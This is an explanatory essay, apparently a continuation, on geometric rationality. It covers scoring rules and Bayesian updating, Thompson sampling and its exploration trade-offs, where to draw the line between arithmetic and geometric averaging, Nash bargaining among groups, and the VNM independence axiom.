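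Uncertain evidence provides another reason. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) worked out how someone who uses the Brier score should respond to it. This person adds the same amount to the probability of each world within an event, instead of multiplying those probabilities by the same factor. Raising the total for the first two of our three worlds from 0.8 to 0.9 gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35. As the total approaches 1, their probabilities approach 0.6 and 0.4, which differ from those given by Bayes' rule.

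Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, regards this as a reason to reject the Brier score. In one of his examples, you are almost sure that a car behind a door is blue, and you give ghosts a probability of 0.05 percent. You consider the two questions unrelated. The door opens, and you become 99 percent sure that the car is red. Adding equal amounts to the probabilities of the worlds with a red car raises your probability of ghosts to about 47 percent. Jeffrey's rule leaves it at 0.05 percent, and Levinstein proves that the log score leads to Jeffrey's rule. One could keep the Brier score and avoid this result by requiring that the ratios between probabilities within each event stay fixed, but he objects that this requirement should follow from the measure of accuracy instead of being added to it.

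The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* cites a proof by Pettigrew that no strictly proper score that adds up separate scores for every proposition leads to Jeffrey's rule in this way. The proof doesn't apply to Levinstein's log score, which uses only the probability assigned to the true world.

Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, make a related complaint about the Brier score. Tom committed a murder, but a detective gives Tom a probability of 1/7 and Dick and Harry 3/7 each. Evidence then clears Harry without bearing on the other two, so the probabilities become 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick. By the Brier score, the detective's inaccuracy rises from 1.10 to 1.13, even though the evidence only eliminated an innocent man. The log score improves, because Tom's probability rises. But the spherical score, which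 is also strictly proper, improves too, so this test alone doesn't single out the logarithm.

Jeffrey Dunn, whose objection Lewis and Fallis discuss, thinks the Brier score may be right about the detective, because he now has most of his confidence in a single innocent man. Lewis and Fallis reply that we should compare probabilities by their ratios, and the ratio of Tom's probability to Dick's hasn't changed. Garrabrant relies on much the same premise when he says that a fall from 0.11 to 0.01 in the probability of the true world is far worse than one from 0.9 to 0.8. Someone who thinks the two losses are equally bad, because both are 0.1, would need another reason to use the logarithm.

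## Why would a learning agent choose its actions at random?

Someone who geometrically maximizes the probability they give to the true world keeps some belief in every world they haven't ruled out. Garrabrant applies the same geometric maximization to actions, and the resulting agent chooses among them at random. This method, Thompson sampling, dates from a 1933 paper on assigning treatments in medical trials.

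### Three ways to act on the same beliefs

In Garrabrant's toy model, an agent takes an action each day, observes what happens and receives a reward. It cares only about today's reward. It has several hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor has three hypotheses about how much three drugs help against a disease:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
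|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Expected benefit | | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Garrabrant compares three rules:

- Expected reward: take the action with the highest average reward over all hypotheses. The doctor gives drug B.
- Plurality: let each hypothesis cast a vote, weighted by its probability, for the action that would be best if it were true. Drug A wins with half the vote.
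- Thompson sampling: choose a probability for each action so as to geometrically maximize the probability of taking the best one.

The third rule maximizes $p_A^{0.5}\,p_C^{0.3}\,p_B^{0.2}$. In general, let $q(a)$ be the total probability of the hypotheses under which action $a$ is best. The agent then maximizes

$$\prod_a p(a)^{q(a)}.$$

As with beliefs, the product is largest when the probabilities equal the exponents, so $p(a) = q(a)$. The doctor gives A 50 percent of the time, C 30 percent and B 20 percent. She can skip this calculation by drawing one hypothesis at random according to her beliefs and treating the patient as if that hypothesis were true.

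The plurality rule maximizes the arithmetic expectation of the same probability, $0.5p_A + 0.3p_C + 0.2p_B$, so it always chooses A. Neither rule depends on the size of the rewards. This gives some protection against being swayed by an improbable hypothesis under which one reward is enormous, but it can also reduce the expected benefit. The doctor who uses Thompson sampling provides an expected benefit of 5.1 today, against 7 from always giving B, so the case for the method has to depend on what she learns.

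### An earlier derivation

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derived the same rule from an engineering problem. A designer has a suitable agent for each possible environment but doesn't know which one the machine will face. The designer builds a single agent whose behavior diverges as little as possible, on average, from that of the agent suited to the true environment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the same direction as in Garrabrant's derivation of Bayes' rule. If the suited agent always takes the best action, its divergence from the new agent on that choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the new agent takes this action. Minimizing the average divergence is then the same as maximizing the product above. The follow-up paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes*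 (2010), calls the result probability matching, a name also used for similar behavior in people and animals.

Ortega and Braun also warn that an agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose the doctor's random draw leads her to give drug C. An agent suited to hypothesis 1 would never do that, so if she applied Bayes' rule to her own choice, she would rule out hypothesis 1 before seeing how the patient responded. She should update only on the patient's response.

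As with Bayes' rule, neither derivation gives a special reason to multiply. The doctor's choice probabilities would also match her beliefs if she maximized an expected Brier score, with the best drug counted as the true outcome. Thompson sampling is an instance of geometric maximization, but its successes are little evidence about whether the geometric expectation is the right average.

### The wolves

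Garrabrant's main argument for the method concerns false hypotheses that an agent never tests. Suppose that each day you can take a road, for a reward of 1, or a path through the woods, for a reward of 2. You assign 10 percent probability to the false hypothesis that wolves attack anyone on the path, which would mean a reward of −100. The expected reward of the path is then −8.2, so under the first rule you take the road. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the road, so walking there never changes the 10 percent, and you avoid the path forever.

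The plurality rule would take the path here, but it would get stuck in the same way if the wolf hypothesis started above 50 percent. With Thompson sampling, even someone who thinks wolves are 60 percent likely takes the path on 40 percent of days, so they find out there are no wolves after an average of two and a half days.

The usual repair is to act at random now and then. If you do this on a fixed 5 percent of days, you learn about the path but go on acting at random forever. You could instead act at random with probability $1/t$ on day $t$, so that random actions become rare. But suppose the hypothesis says that the wolves come only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If a random action is equally likely to be the road or the path, the chance that you never take the path on any of these days is

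$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.29.$$

In that case, the hypothesis controls what you do on those days forever, and they might be the days that matter most.

Thompson sampling explores when the best action depends on which hypothesis is true, and stops when it doesn't. If the road is better under one hypothesis and the path is better under another, the two hypotheses must predict different rewards for at least one of the routes. The agent takes each route with some probability, so it eventually gets evidence against the false hypothesis. Garrabrant concludes that the probability of taking the right action approaches 1, provided that the true hypothesis started with a positive probability.

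The comparison is somewhat unfair to maximizing expected reward, because the agent in the toy model considers only the current day's reward. Trying the path once loses an average of 9.2 units compared with taking the road, but it has a 90 percent chance of gaining the agent one unit on every later day. If an attack wouldn't stop the agent from continuing, a maximizer that counted future rewards would try the path whenever at least 11 days remained afterward.

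Looking ahead doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that an agent with the highest expected reward under its own beliefs doesn't learn to act optimally in every computable environment. The Gittins index gives the best far-sighted policy for independent actions when the agent discounts future rewards, but *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that an agent who follows it may take the best action only finitely many times. Such an agent makes no mistake given its beliefs, because it expects further tests to lose more reward than they would gain. Whether that is a failure depends on whether we judge an agent by its own beliefs or by how it eventually does in the real world.

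The far-sighted Gittins policy can do better in the short run. Ortega and Braun tested both methods on a slot machine with ten levers over 1,000 rounds. The two methods performed essentially equally well by the end, but the Gittins policy did significantly better early on. An agent that usually took the lever that looked best, and occasionally a random one, pulled the best lever only about 60 percent of the time.

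### What is proved about the long run?

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of Garrabrant's claim for agents that look ahead. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, follows the best policy under it for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, and then draws again. If the agent has a countable list of hypotheses that includes the truth, the expected gap in value between its policy and the best policy shrinks to zero.

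The agent may still keep making mistakes forever. In a simplified version of the counterexample, a job pays half a unit a day, and a locked room would pay a full unit. The room might unlock on any future day, or never. If it never does, the agent still leaves its job to check the door infinitely many times, even though the chance that it does so on a given day approaches zero.

The theorem also allows disasters. Once an agent is in a trap where every action is equally bad, whatever it does is optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this guarantee has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure. In the wolf example, an agent that believes there is a 10 percent chance of wolves has a 90 percent chance of taking the path on the first day, even if the wolves are real and deadly. To prove that the average loss per day goes to zero, Leike and colleagues have to assume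 that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

For simpler problems, there are bounds on regret, the total reward an agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Suppose an agent faces $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ possible states and $A$ actions, and can earn up to one unit of reward per step. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for large $K$ the expected regret of unmodified Thompson sampling grows no faster than $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles this bound. No other method can guarantee a slower rate for every set of initial beliefs. The expected regret is an average over environments drawn from the agent's initial beliefs, so the result assumes that those beliefs are a fair guide to the environments it will face.

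### The price of matching

Suppose you have one chance to guess the color of a ball in a sealed box, and you think there is a 70 percent chance it is red and a 30 percent chance it is blue. If you guess red, your chance of being right is 70 percent. If you choose your guess at random to match your beliefs, saying red with probability 70 percent and blue with probability 30 percent, your chance of being right falls to $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ percent. Nothing you learn makes up for the lower accuracy, because you don't get a second guess.

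*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that, over many rounds, Thompson sampling takes a suboptimal action at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy. An early version of the AI model GPT-5.6 found the proof. For the box, the ratio is 42 to 30, or 1.4. The ratio is close to 2 when the agent is nearly certain, because someone who is 99 percent sure is wrong 1.98 percent of the time by matching and 1 percent of the time by always choosing the likelier option. The theorem requires the actions to be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others, and it counts every suboptimal action equally, however small the loss.

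Qu and colleagues have an explanation of what the agent gets for this price. They show that, with two actions, Thompson sampling chooses the expected reward $x$ for the next round that minimizes

$$(M - x)^2 + c\,x.$$

Here $M$ is the reward the agent would expect if it knew which action was better, and $c$ is the covariance between the gap in the two actions' average rewards and the sign of that gap. The covariance is zero if the agent is sure which action is better, and large if the agent is unsure and choosing the worse action would lose a lot of reward. The first term favors the action that looks better, and the second favors choosing that action less often.

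In the box example, with one unit for a correct guess, $M = 1$ and $c = 0.84$. The minimum of $(1-x)^2 + 0.84x$ is at $x = 0.58$, as before. If we reduced $c$ by 30 percent, the agent would always guess red. Qu and colleagues prove that multiplying $c$ by any constant other than 1 can make an agent commit to one action forever while the other might still be better. But $c$ measures uncertainty whether or not the agent can reduce it, so the agent explores even when there is nothing to learn.

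### The lock

A commenter on Garrabrant's post thought that Thompson sampling was too perfectionist, and gave an example. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. Each round, you can guess the combination, which pays 10 units if you are right and 1 if you are wrong, or pass, which pays 9. Each of the million possible combinations is a hypothesis, and the best action under each is to enter that combination. Passing isn't the best action under any hypothesis, so Thompson sampling never passes, even though a first guess has an expected reward of only 1.000009.

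If you never repeat a wrong guess, you need about 500,000 guesses on average, and each wrong one loses 8 units compared with passing. Once you have the combination, you gain 1 unit per round over passing, so recovering the loss takes about 4 million more rounds. Gathering information doesn't justify the guessing, because Thompson sampling would keep guessing even in a version the commenter also considered, where you can pass and still find out whether a combination is right.

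The long-run results don't help much here. There are a million and one actions, so the bound of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ is larger than the number of rounds for the first million rounds. The result about mistakes doesn't apply, since exactly one combination is right and the actions therefore aren't independent. It would also count every pass as a mistake. Leike and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which one safe action always gives slightly less than the maximum reward. Of the $n$ other actions, one gives the maximum and the rest give nothing. If the safe action falls short by 0.01 and there are 1,000 others, taking the safe action for 1,000 rounds loses 10 units of reward, while Thompson sampling loses about 500.

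As the commenter recognized, the plurality rule never passes either, so the geometric expectation isn't the cause. Both rules first reduce each hypothesis to its single best action, which discards the information that passing is nearly as good. Garrabrant agreed that this step and the multiplication are separate choices. One could skip the step and let the hypotheses bargain directly over expected reward. If the zero point were no reward, the agent would then pass, and the doctor in the first example would always give drug B. But the result would depend on the choice of zero points, a dependence Thompson sampling avoids. The agent would also pass if we treated the combination as random within a single hypothesis.

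### Settling for good enough

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, propose a smaller change. They consider an agent with a huge number of actions, each with a fixed reward drawn evenly from 0 to 1, which the agent learns exactly by trying it once. With infinitely many actions, Thompson sampling never repeats one, because there is always a better one it hasn't tried, so its average reward stays at a half. An agent that settles for the first action worth at least 0.9 needs about ten tries to find it.

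Satisficing Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the one the agent would settle for, instead of the probability that it is the best. If each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\alpha$, the discounted regret in the infinite example is $1/(2(1-\alpha))$ for ordinary Thompson sampling and at most $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ for the satisficing version. For $\alpha = 0.99$, these are 50 and at most 10, and for $\alpha = 0.9999$, they are 5,000 and at most 100.

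In the lock example, passing is within 1 unit of the best action under every hypothesis. An agent that accepts a shortfall of 1, and considers passing first, would always pass. This tolerance restores some of the information about reward size that Thompson sampling discards, but someone has to choose its level. A very patient agent with a high tolerance would settle too early.

### Where it explores too little

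Thompson sampling can also be too cautious. Suppose two actions have the same expected reward, but you know one well and have hardly tried the other. Trying the unfamiliar one is better, since you lose no expected reward and might learn something. But if your beliefs about its reward are symmetric, Thompson sampling picks each action half the time.

Qu and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with the policy that minimizes the sum of each round's squared expected loss, an objective they chose because it keeps regret low over any number of rounds. If your beliefs about the unfamiliar action follow a normal distribution, that policy always takes it when its expected reward is no more than 0.276 standard deviations below the known action's. At that threshold, Thompson sampling would take it only 39 percent of the time. In their simulation, the policy that minimizes squared losses had substantially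 lower regret than Thompson sampling.

The problem can be worse when each action has many features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Leike and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because when the weights can take any value, the exact true weights have a prior probability of zero. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, discuss known examples where the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. These contain a "trap" action that is worse than the best one and gives no information, like the road in the wolf example. Someone who was 99.9 percent sure of the wolves would leave the road only once in a thousand days, and would learn nothing on the other days. Abeille and colleagues also prove that unmodified Thompson sampling does nearly as well as any method can if the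 set of available actions is smoothly rounded, like a ball, so that a small change in beliefs leads to a small change in action.

For other sets of actions, the usual remedy is to make the agent less confident in its beliefs. In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) describe this as raising the probability of each observation to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With $d$ features, the power should be proportional to $1/d$, so each observation gets only a fraction of its usual weight. Without this, the agent's beliefs narrow so fast that it rarely draws a hypothesis optimistic enough to make it explore. With the remedy, however, the bound on regret is proportional to $d^{3/2}$, while the best possible rate is proportional to $d$, so with 100 features the bound is about ten times as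 high.

Optimism also helps experimenters who want to analyze the data afterward. If two treatments are equally good, the share of patients that Thompson sampling assigns to each can vary widely between experiments, which can make the usual confidence intervals invalid. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) shows that either widening the agent's beliefs or adding a bonus for less-tried actions fixes this problem by making the shares nearly equal. Either change slightly reduces the reward.

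Another version, Feel-Good Thompson Sampling, is more likely to draw hypotheses that predict high rewards. Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, compared it with the ordinary method on eleven benchmarks. It generally did better on the simpler problems, where the agent could draw accurately from its beliefs, but tended to do worse when the agent predicted rewards with a neural network and could draw only approximately. In several cases its performance collapsed while ordinary Thompson sampling remained competitive.

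## Which uncertainties should be multiplied over, and which added?

An agent facing the suitcase lock keeps guessing when each combination is a separate hypothesis, but passes when the combination is random within a single hypothesis. Its beliefs and rewards are the same in both cases. The only difference is which uncertainty it averages by multiplying and which by adding. Garrabrant calls the line between the two the AM–GM boundary, for arithmetic mean and geometric mean.

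In the general form of the framework, the agent sorts everything at stake into clusters. It takes an arithmetic expectation within each cluster and a geometric expectation across them:

$$\prod_c \Big(\sum_x P_c(x)\,u_c(x)\Big)^{w_c}.$$

Here $u_c(x)$ is what cluster $c$ gets in outcome $x$, $P_c(x)$ is the probability of that outcome within the cluster, and $w_c$ is the cluster's weight. Each person is a cluster in Nash bargaining, and each hypothesis is a cluster in Thompson sampling. An expected-utility maximizer puts everything into a single cluster, while a Kelly bettor puts each possible outcome in its own cluster.

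### The order of averaging

Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world, and in each state you have one unit of some good to divide between two people with equal weight. The table shows scores for three ways of doing this. In its last row, there are instead two units in one state and none in the other.

| | Add over states, then multiply over people | Multiply over people, then add over states | Multiply over everything |
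|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 gets the unit in both states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 1 gets it in one state, person 2 in the other | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| They split it equally in both states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each gets a whole unit in one state and nothing in the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first column uses Garrabrant's order. In the second row, each person expects half a unit, and the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. In the other two columns, someone has a zero, which makes the product zero.

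Economists have long disagreed about whether to judge fairness before or after uncertainty resolves. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) uses an example about climate change to argue against judging it beforehand. Suppose everyone now has a utility of 5, and a change in the climate would leave half the world with 9 and the other half with 1, but nobody knows which half would gain. Everyone's expected utility is still 5, so a rule that first takes each person's expected utility, then the geometric mean across people, is indifferent to the change. Yet whichever half gains, the geometric mean of people's actual utilities will fall from 5 to 3, so the change is certain to make things much worse by the rule's own measure.

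Multiplying over everything has a different fault. Suppose a gamble gives everyone the same utility, either 9 or 1 with equal probability. Each person would prefer this gamble to a sure 4, since its expected utility is 5. But its geometric expectation is 3, so the rule ranks the sure 4 higher against everyone's wishes, even though the gamble creates no inequality.

Fleurbaey proposes to find, for each state, the utility that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then to average these utilities over the states. The middle column does this using the geometric mean. This gives the climate change a value of 3 and the shared gamble a value of 5, which both seem right. But Fleurbaey concedes that we can then no longer easily evaluate one part of a population separately from the rest. Suppose the only living person faces a gamble between 9 and 1, and one dead person has a fixed utility of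 1. The geometric mean of their utilities is either 3 or 1, which averages to 2. A sure 4 for the living person would also give 2, so the gamble is worth 4. Without the dead person, it would be worth 5. In Garrabrant's order, it is worth 5 either way, because a fixed utility multiplies the score of every option by the same number.

Probably no way of multiplying over people avoids every problem of this kind. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it never passes up a chance to make everyone better off and also meets a linearity condition. Roughly, the condition is that when a coin toss determines which options are available, choosing before the toss gives the same expected utilities as choosing after it. Someone who multiplies over people therefore has to decide whether to judge the options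 before or after such uncertainty is resolved.

When people's utilities are independent, multiplying before or after taking expectations gives the same product. Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, show that when items have uncertain value, the allocation with the highest product of expected utilities then also has the highest expected product. If two people each flip their own coin for a unit of utility, the product of their expectations is 0.25, and so is the expected product, since both win a quarter of the time. In the table's second row, one person wins exactly when the other loses, so the expected product is 0. The order matters even for independent coin flips if we take the square root of the product. They score 0.25 if we take the root in each state and then average, but 0.5 if we average each person's utility first. Biologists draw a similar distinction between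 independent and shared risks, and designers of reinforcement learning algorithms face the same choice of order.

### Clusters that are too large or too small

One of Igarashi and Oh's examples also shows that adding inside a cluster can favor an allocation that will probably leave someone with nothing. Tina, who cares only about tuna, and Sam, who cares only about salmon, must divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored and has, for each kind of fish, a 1 percent chance of holding 1,000 tons and a 99 percent chance of holding none. The product of their expected catches is highest if one of them, say Tina, takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, because each then expects 10 tons. But Sam has a 99 percent chance of catching nothing. If we treated his possible futures as separate parties, that allocation would score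 zero. It would then be better to give each of them a known ground and let either have the third as well, for a geometric expectation of about 5.1 tons.

Garrabrant says the parts of a cluster may exploit one another, meaning that the agent maximizes their total regardless of which part gets it. Here, the lucky Sam exploits 99 unlucky ones. The same happens when a utilitarian puts Cookie Monster in one cluster with everyone else, or when an agent puts all its hypotheses in one cluster and stays on the road because of the wolf hypothesis.

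Clusters can also be too small. Suppose one meal would give you 3 units of pleasure and another 1 unit, and we treat each unit as its own cluster, whose utility is the probability that you choose its meal. If you choose the first meal with probability $p$, the product of these utilities is $p^3(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 3/4$. You would pick the worse meal a quarter of the time, although you know which is better and have nothing to learn by trying both. Garrabrant warns that an agent divided this finely takes actions in proportion to their utilities and never really maximizes anything.

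For moral theories, both sizes of cluster seem wrong. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is torn between a theory that favors giving to the poor and one that favors animal welfare. Each theory values money for its cause linearly. If each theory is a cluster and James trusts them equally, he should be indifferent between splitting his budget in half and flipping a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their giving would be just as happy to flip a coin. We could make splitting strictly better by treating each theory as two parties, one for heads and one for tails. But if we did the same for all of a theory's risks, we would have to reject any project with a small chance of achieving nothing, however promising it was.

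### Saving the world and playing video games

Garrabrant gives an example where the boundary changes how you spend your time. Two thirds of you wants to save the world, and one third wants to play video games. If the two parts bargain over your time, you spend two thirds of it working and one third playing. But you might be in any of five equally likely kinds of world, where the same amount of work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good. The part that wants to save the world proposes working more in the worlds where work does more good.

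Let $p_i$ be the share of your time you spend working in world $i$. The good you do is $S = p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$, added up over the worlds. If a single part of you wants to play, and cares only about total playing time, you maximize

$$S^{2/3}\,(5 - p_1 - p_2 - p_3 - p_4 - p_5)^{1/3}.$$

The best work shares are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which make $S$ 12 and playing time 2. At that point, a little more work in world $i$ raises the logarithm of the product at the rate $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac{i}{12}$ by increasing $S$, and lowers it at the rate $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12$ by reducing playing time. These rates are equal in world 3, so work is worthwhile in worlds 4 and 5 but not in worlds 1 and 2. Both parts do better than if you worked two thirds of the time in every world, which would give 10 units of good and a playing time of 1.67.

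But you never play at all in three of the worlds. Garrabrant considers this a mistake for most people, because the desire to play is local: it is a desire to play in this world, and extra playing time in some other world doesn't satisfy it. He therefore replaces the single player with five, one for each world, and gives each a weight of 1/15. You now maximize

$$S^{10/15}\,\big[(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)(1-p_5)\big]^{1/15}.$$

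We can find the maximum by multiplying each factor $1 - p_i$ by $10i$, which doesn't change which plan is best. The score is then the geometric mean of fifteen numbers: $S$ ten times, and $10i(1-p_i)$ once for each world. These numbers add up to $10S + 10(15 - S) = 150$ for every plan, so their average is 10. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average, and equals it only when all the numbers are equal. The score is therefore highest when each number is 10, which means $1 - p_i = 1/i$.

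| Parties | Work share in worlds 1 to 5 | Good done | Total play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate saver and player in each world | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 10 | 1.67 |
| One saver, one player | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2 |
| One saver, five local players | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |
| None: all utilities added, with enormous value on saving the world | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 0 |

Splitting the player matters here because the five players, unlike identical copies, want different things. It also changes who gains from planning across worlds. With one player, both sides do better than in the first row, but with five, the good done falls back to 10 and the only gain is more playing time.

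In world 5, though, you play only a fifth of the time, less than the third you would get if that world bargained alone, because the saver cares about every world and gives up work in the worlds where work achieves least. The calculation assumes that you keep to a plan made before you knew which world you were in. Garrabrant thinks one could argue for more play, since the parts of you in other worlds aren't there to enforce the plan, but he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for less.

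He tests whether a desire is local by imagining that he asks the part that wants to play, before it knows which world it is in, whether it would prefer more total play concentrated in a few worlds or less play spread evenly. He expects it to choose the even spread. But a single player who gets less out of each extra hour might give the same answer. If that player's utility in each world were the square root of playing time, the best plan would also include some play in every world, from all of your time in world 1 down to about 6 percent in world 5. So we can't tell from the answer whether to draw five boundaries or give one player a different utility function.

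### Where should the line go?

Garrabrant says that the right boundary depends on the context. He endorses letting some parts of himself exploit each other but not others, and thinks the same about his family, country and species. He aimed only to provide a language for discussing this. Two commenters independently suggested adding things that can be measured on a common scale and multiplying those that can't. Under that rule, we would multiply people's utilities, which have no agreed common scale. But we would add across a Kelly bettor's possible selves, who all count the same dollars, and across the five players, who all count hours of play. If multiplying is right in those two cases, a common scale isn't enough reason to add.

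A related proposal is to put parties in one cluster if they are willing to sacrifice for one another. One commenter described these as parties who accept any change in which the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the winners don't compensate the losers. This gives the right answer for the five players, since the one in world 5 doesn't want to give up its playing time for the one in world 1. The proposal is harder to apply when nobody can ask the parties, as with Sam's possible futures. Willingness can also be one-sided, or depend on the size of the sacrifice. A parent might give up a great deal for a child who would give up little in return, and the proposal doesn't specify whether they belong in one cluster.

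Whether a preference concerns only its own world is clearer for the video games than for most other things. Some people want money only to spend it themselves, and others want to give it away. A bettor who wants to spend the money has local selves with a claim to bargain, while one who wants to give it away might care only about the total given across all possible worlds and so maximize expected money. Kelly betting would then depend on what the money is for, which seems reasonable, but we would lose a general argument for Kelly betting.

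Garrabrant also suggests that we might eventually want large clusters but keep them small while we are still exploring and learning. For hypotheses, this fits the evidence on Thompson sampling. Separate clusters give the agent a reason to test the path through the woods. With the sealed box, the agent gets only one try, so separate clusters just make its guess worse. But how much we have left to learn is a poor basis for drawing boundaries between people. Even if we knew everything about Ann and Ben, we might still think it unfair to sacrifice one for the other.

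### Groups inside groups

When groups of people bargain with each other, we might hope that the result doesn't depend on who belongs to which group. Kelly bettors have this property at fair odds. Suppose Bob and Brenda form one group, Charlie and Clarisse form another, and the four must divide 100 dollars. Each person's zero point is getting no money. If each group scores an outcome by the product of its members' gains, and the groups maximize the product of their scores, they maximize the product of all four gains. Everyone gets 25 dollars, as they would without groups.

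This works because a product of products is a single product. It fails if a group adds between the two layers, for instance by multiplying over its members in each state and then averaging over states.

It also fails if the groups have disagreement points of their own. Let $B$ and $C$ be the groups' scores, and $D_B$ and $D_C$ the scores they would get if the groups failed to agree. They now maximize

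$$(B - D_B)(C - D_C) = BC - D_C B - D_B C + D_B D_C.$$

The last term is a constant, but the two before it are cross terms that change which outcome is best. Suppose Bob and Brenda could get 10 dollars each by acting together without the others, and Charlie and Clarisse could get nothing. If Bob and Brenda each receive $x$, the groups maximize $(x^2 - 100)(50 - x)^2$, which gives Bob and Brenda about 26.86 dollars each. If the groups instead score outcomes by the geometric mean of their members' gains, they maximize $(x - 10)(50 - x)$, which gives Bob and Brenda 30 dollars each. A group acting alone would rank its options the same way with either score, but the choice of score affects the result once we subtract a disagreement point.

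Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, avoid the cross terms by treating what a group could get alone as a constraint. They subtract only individual disagreement payoffs, then maximize the product over outcomes where no group could make all its members better off by leaving. Bob and Brenda's joint fallback of 20 dollars has no effect, because an equal division already gives them 50 between them. If the fallback were 70 dollars, to divide as they liked, they would get 35 each and the others 15 each.

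Vohra and Ray derive this rule from versions of Nash's axioms and one new axiom. Suppose the rule would accept outcome X when the only alternative is Y. The new axiom requires that there is some way to enlarge everyone's payoffs, by the same factors in X and Y, so that the rule would still accept X. They consider this axiom natural and weak, but acknowledge that its implications are striking. Their rule still takes a product over individuals, but groups matter whenever one of them has a good enough alternative.

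Grouping can also change the result through the weights, even when every zero point belongs to an individual. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues) studies a rule that counts every group equally, so each member's exponent is one divided by the group's size. If three people divide 90 dollars separately, each gets 30. If two of them unite, they get 22.50 each and the third gets 45. This loss from uniting is known as the Harsanyi paradox, or the joint-bargaining paradox. *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues) finds that, under its solution, uniting never benefits a group's members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but can benefit them in other situations.

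A group's weight could instead grow with its size. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterize a family of rules in which a group of $c$ people has bargaining power proportional to $c^{\alpha}$, for some constant $\alpha \geq 0$. With $\alpha = 0$, every group counts equally, and the pair loses by uniting. With $\alpha = 1$, each person adds the same weight to any group, so each member of the pair still gets 30 dollars. With $\alpha = 2$, the pair has four times the third person's power, and each member gets 36 dollars. Only $\alpha = 1$ makes the division independent of how people group themselves. Bergantiños and colleagues think the paradox matters less when people can't leave their groups, as when countries made up of local governments negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions.

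## Can it be rational to prefer a coin flip to each of its outcomes?

A group that multiplies its members' expected utilities can, as we saw, strictly prefer a coin flip between two options to either option. An expected-utility maximizer never does. Since the VNM axioms rule out this preference, Garrabrant gives up one of them, independence. (The trouble with continuity, which comes from outcomes worth zero, is a separate matter.)

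His argument uses a formal definition, which he considers provisional. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over utility functions whose values lie between 0 and 1. An agent's preferences are geometrically rational if, for some such $P$, the agent likes lottery $M$ at least as much as lottery $L$ exactly when

$$G_{U\sim P}\,E_{O\sim L}[U(O)] \;\le\; G_{U\sim P}\,E_{O\sim M}[U(O)].$$

To score a lottery, we work out its expected utility under each utility function and take the geometric expectation of the results, with the probabilities in $P$ as weights. If $P$ gives all its probability to one utility function, the score is the ordinary expected utility under that function. The definition therefore includes agents who satisfy the VNM axioms, as well as some who don't.

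Suppose two patients with equal weight need the only available kidney. Getting it is worth 1 to either patient, and going without is worth 0. If the first patient gets it with probability $p$, the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0 if we give the kidney to either patient outright, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if we flip a fair coin. As in Thompson sampling, the score is highest when each patient's chance equals their weight, so a patient with a weight of 2/3 would get a 2/3 chance.

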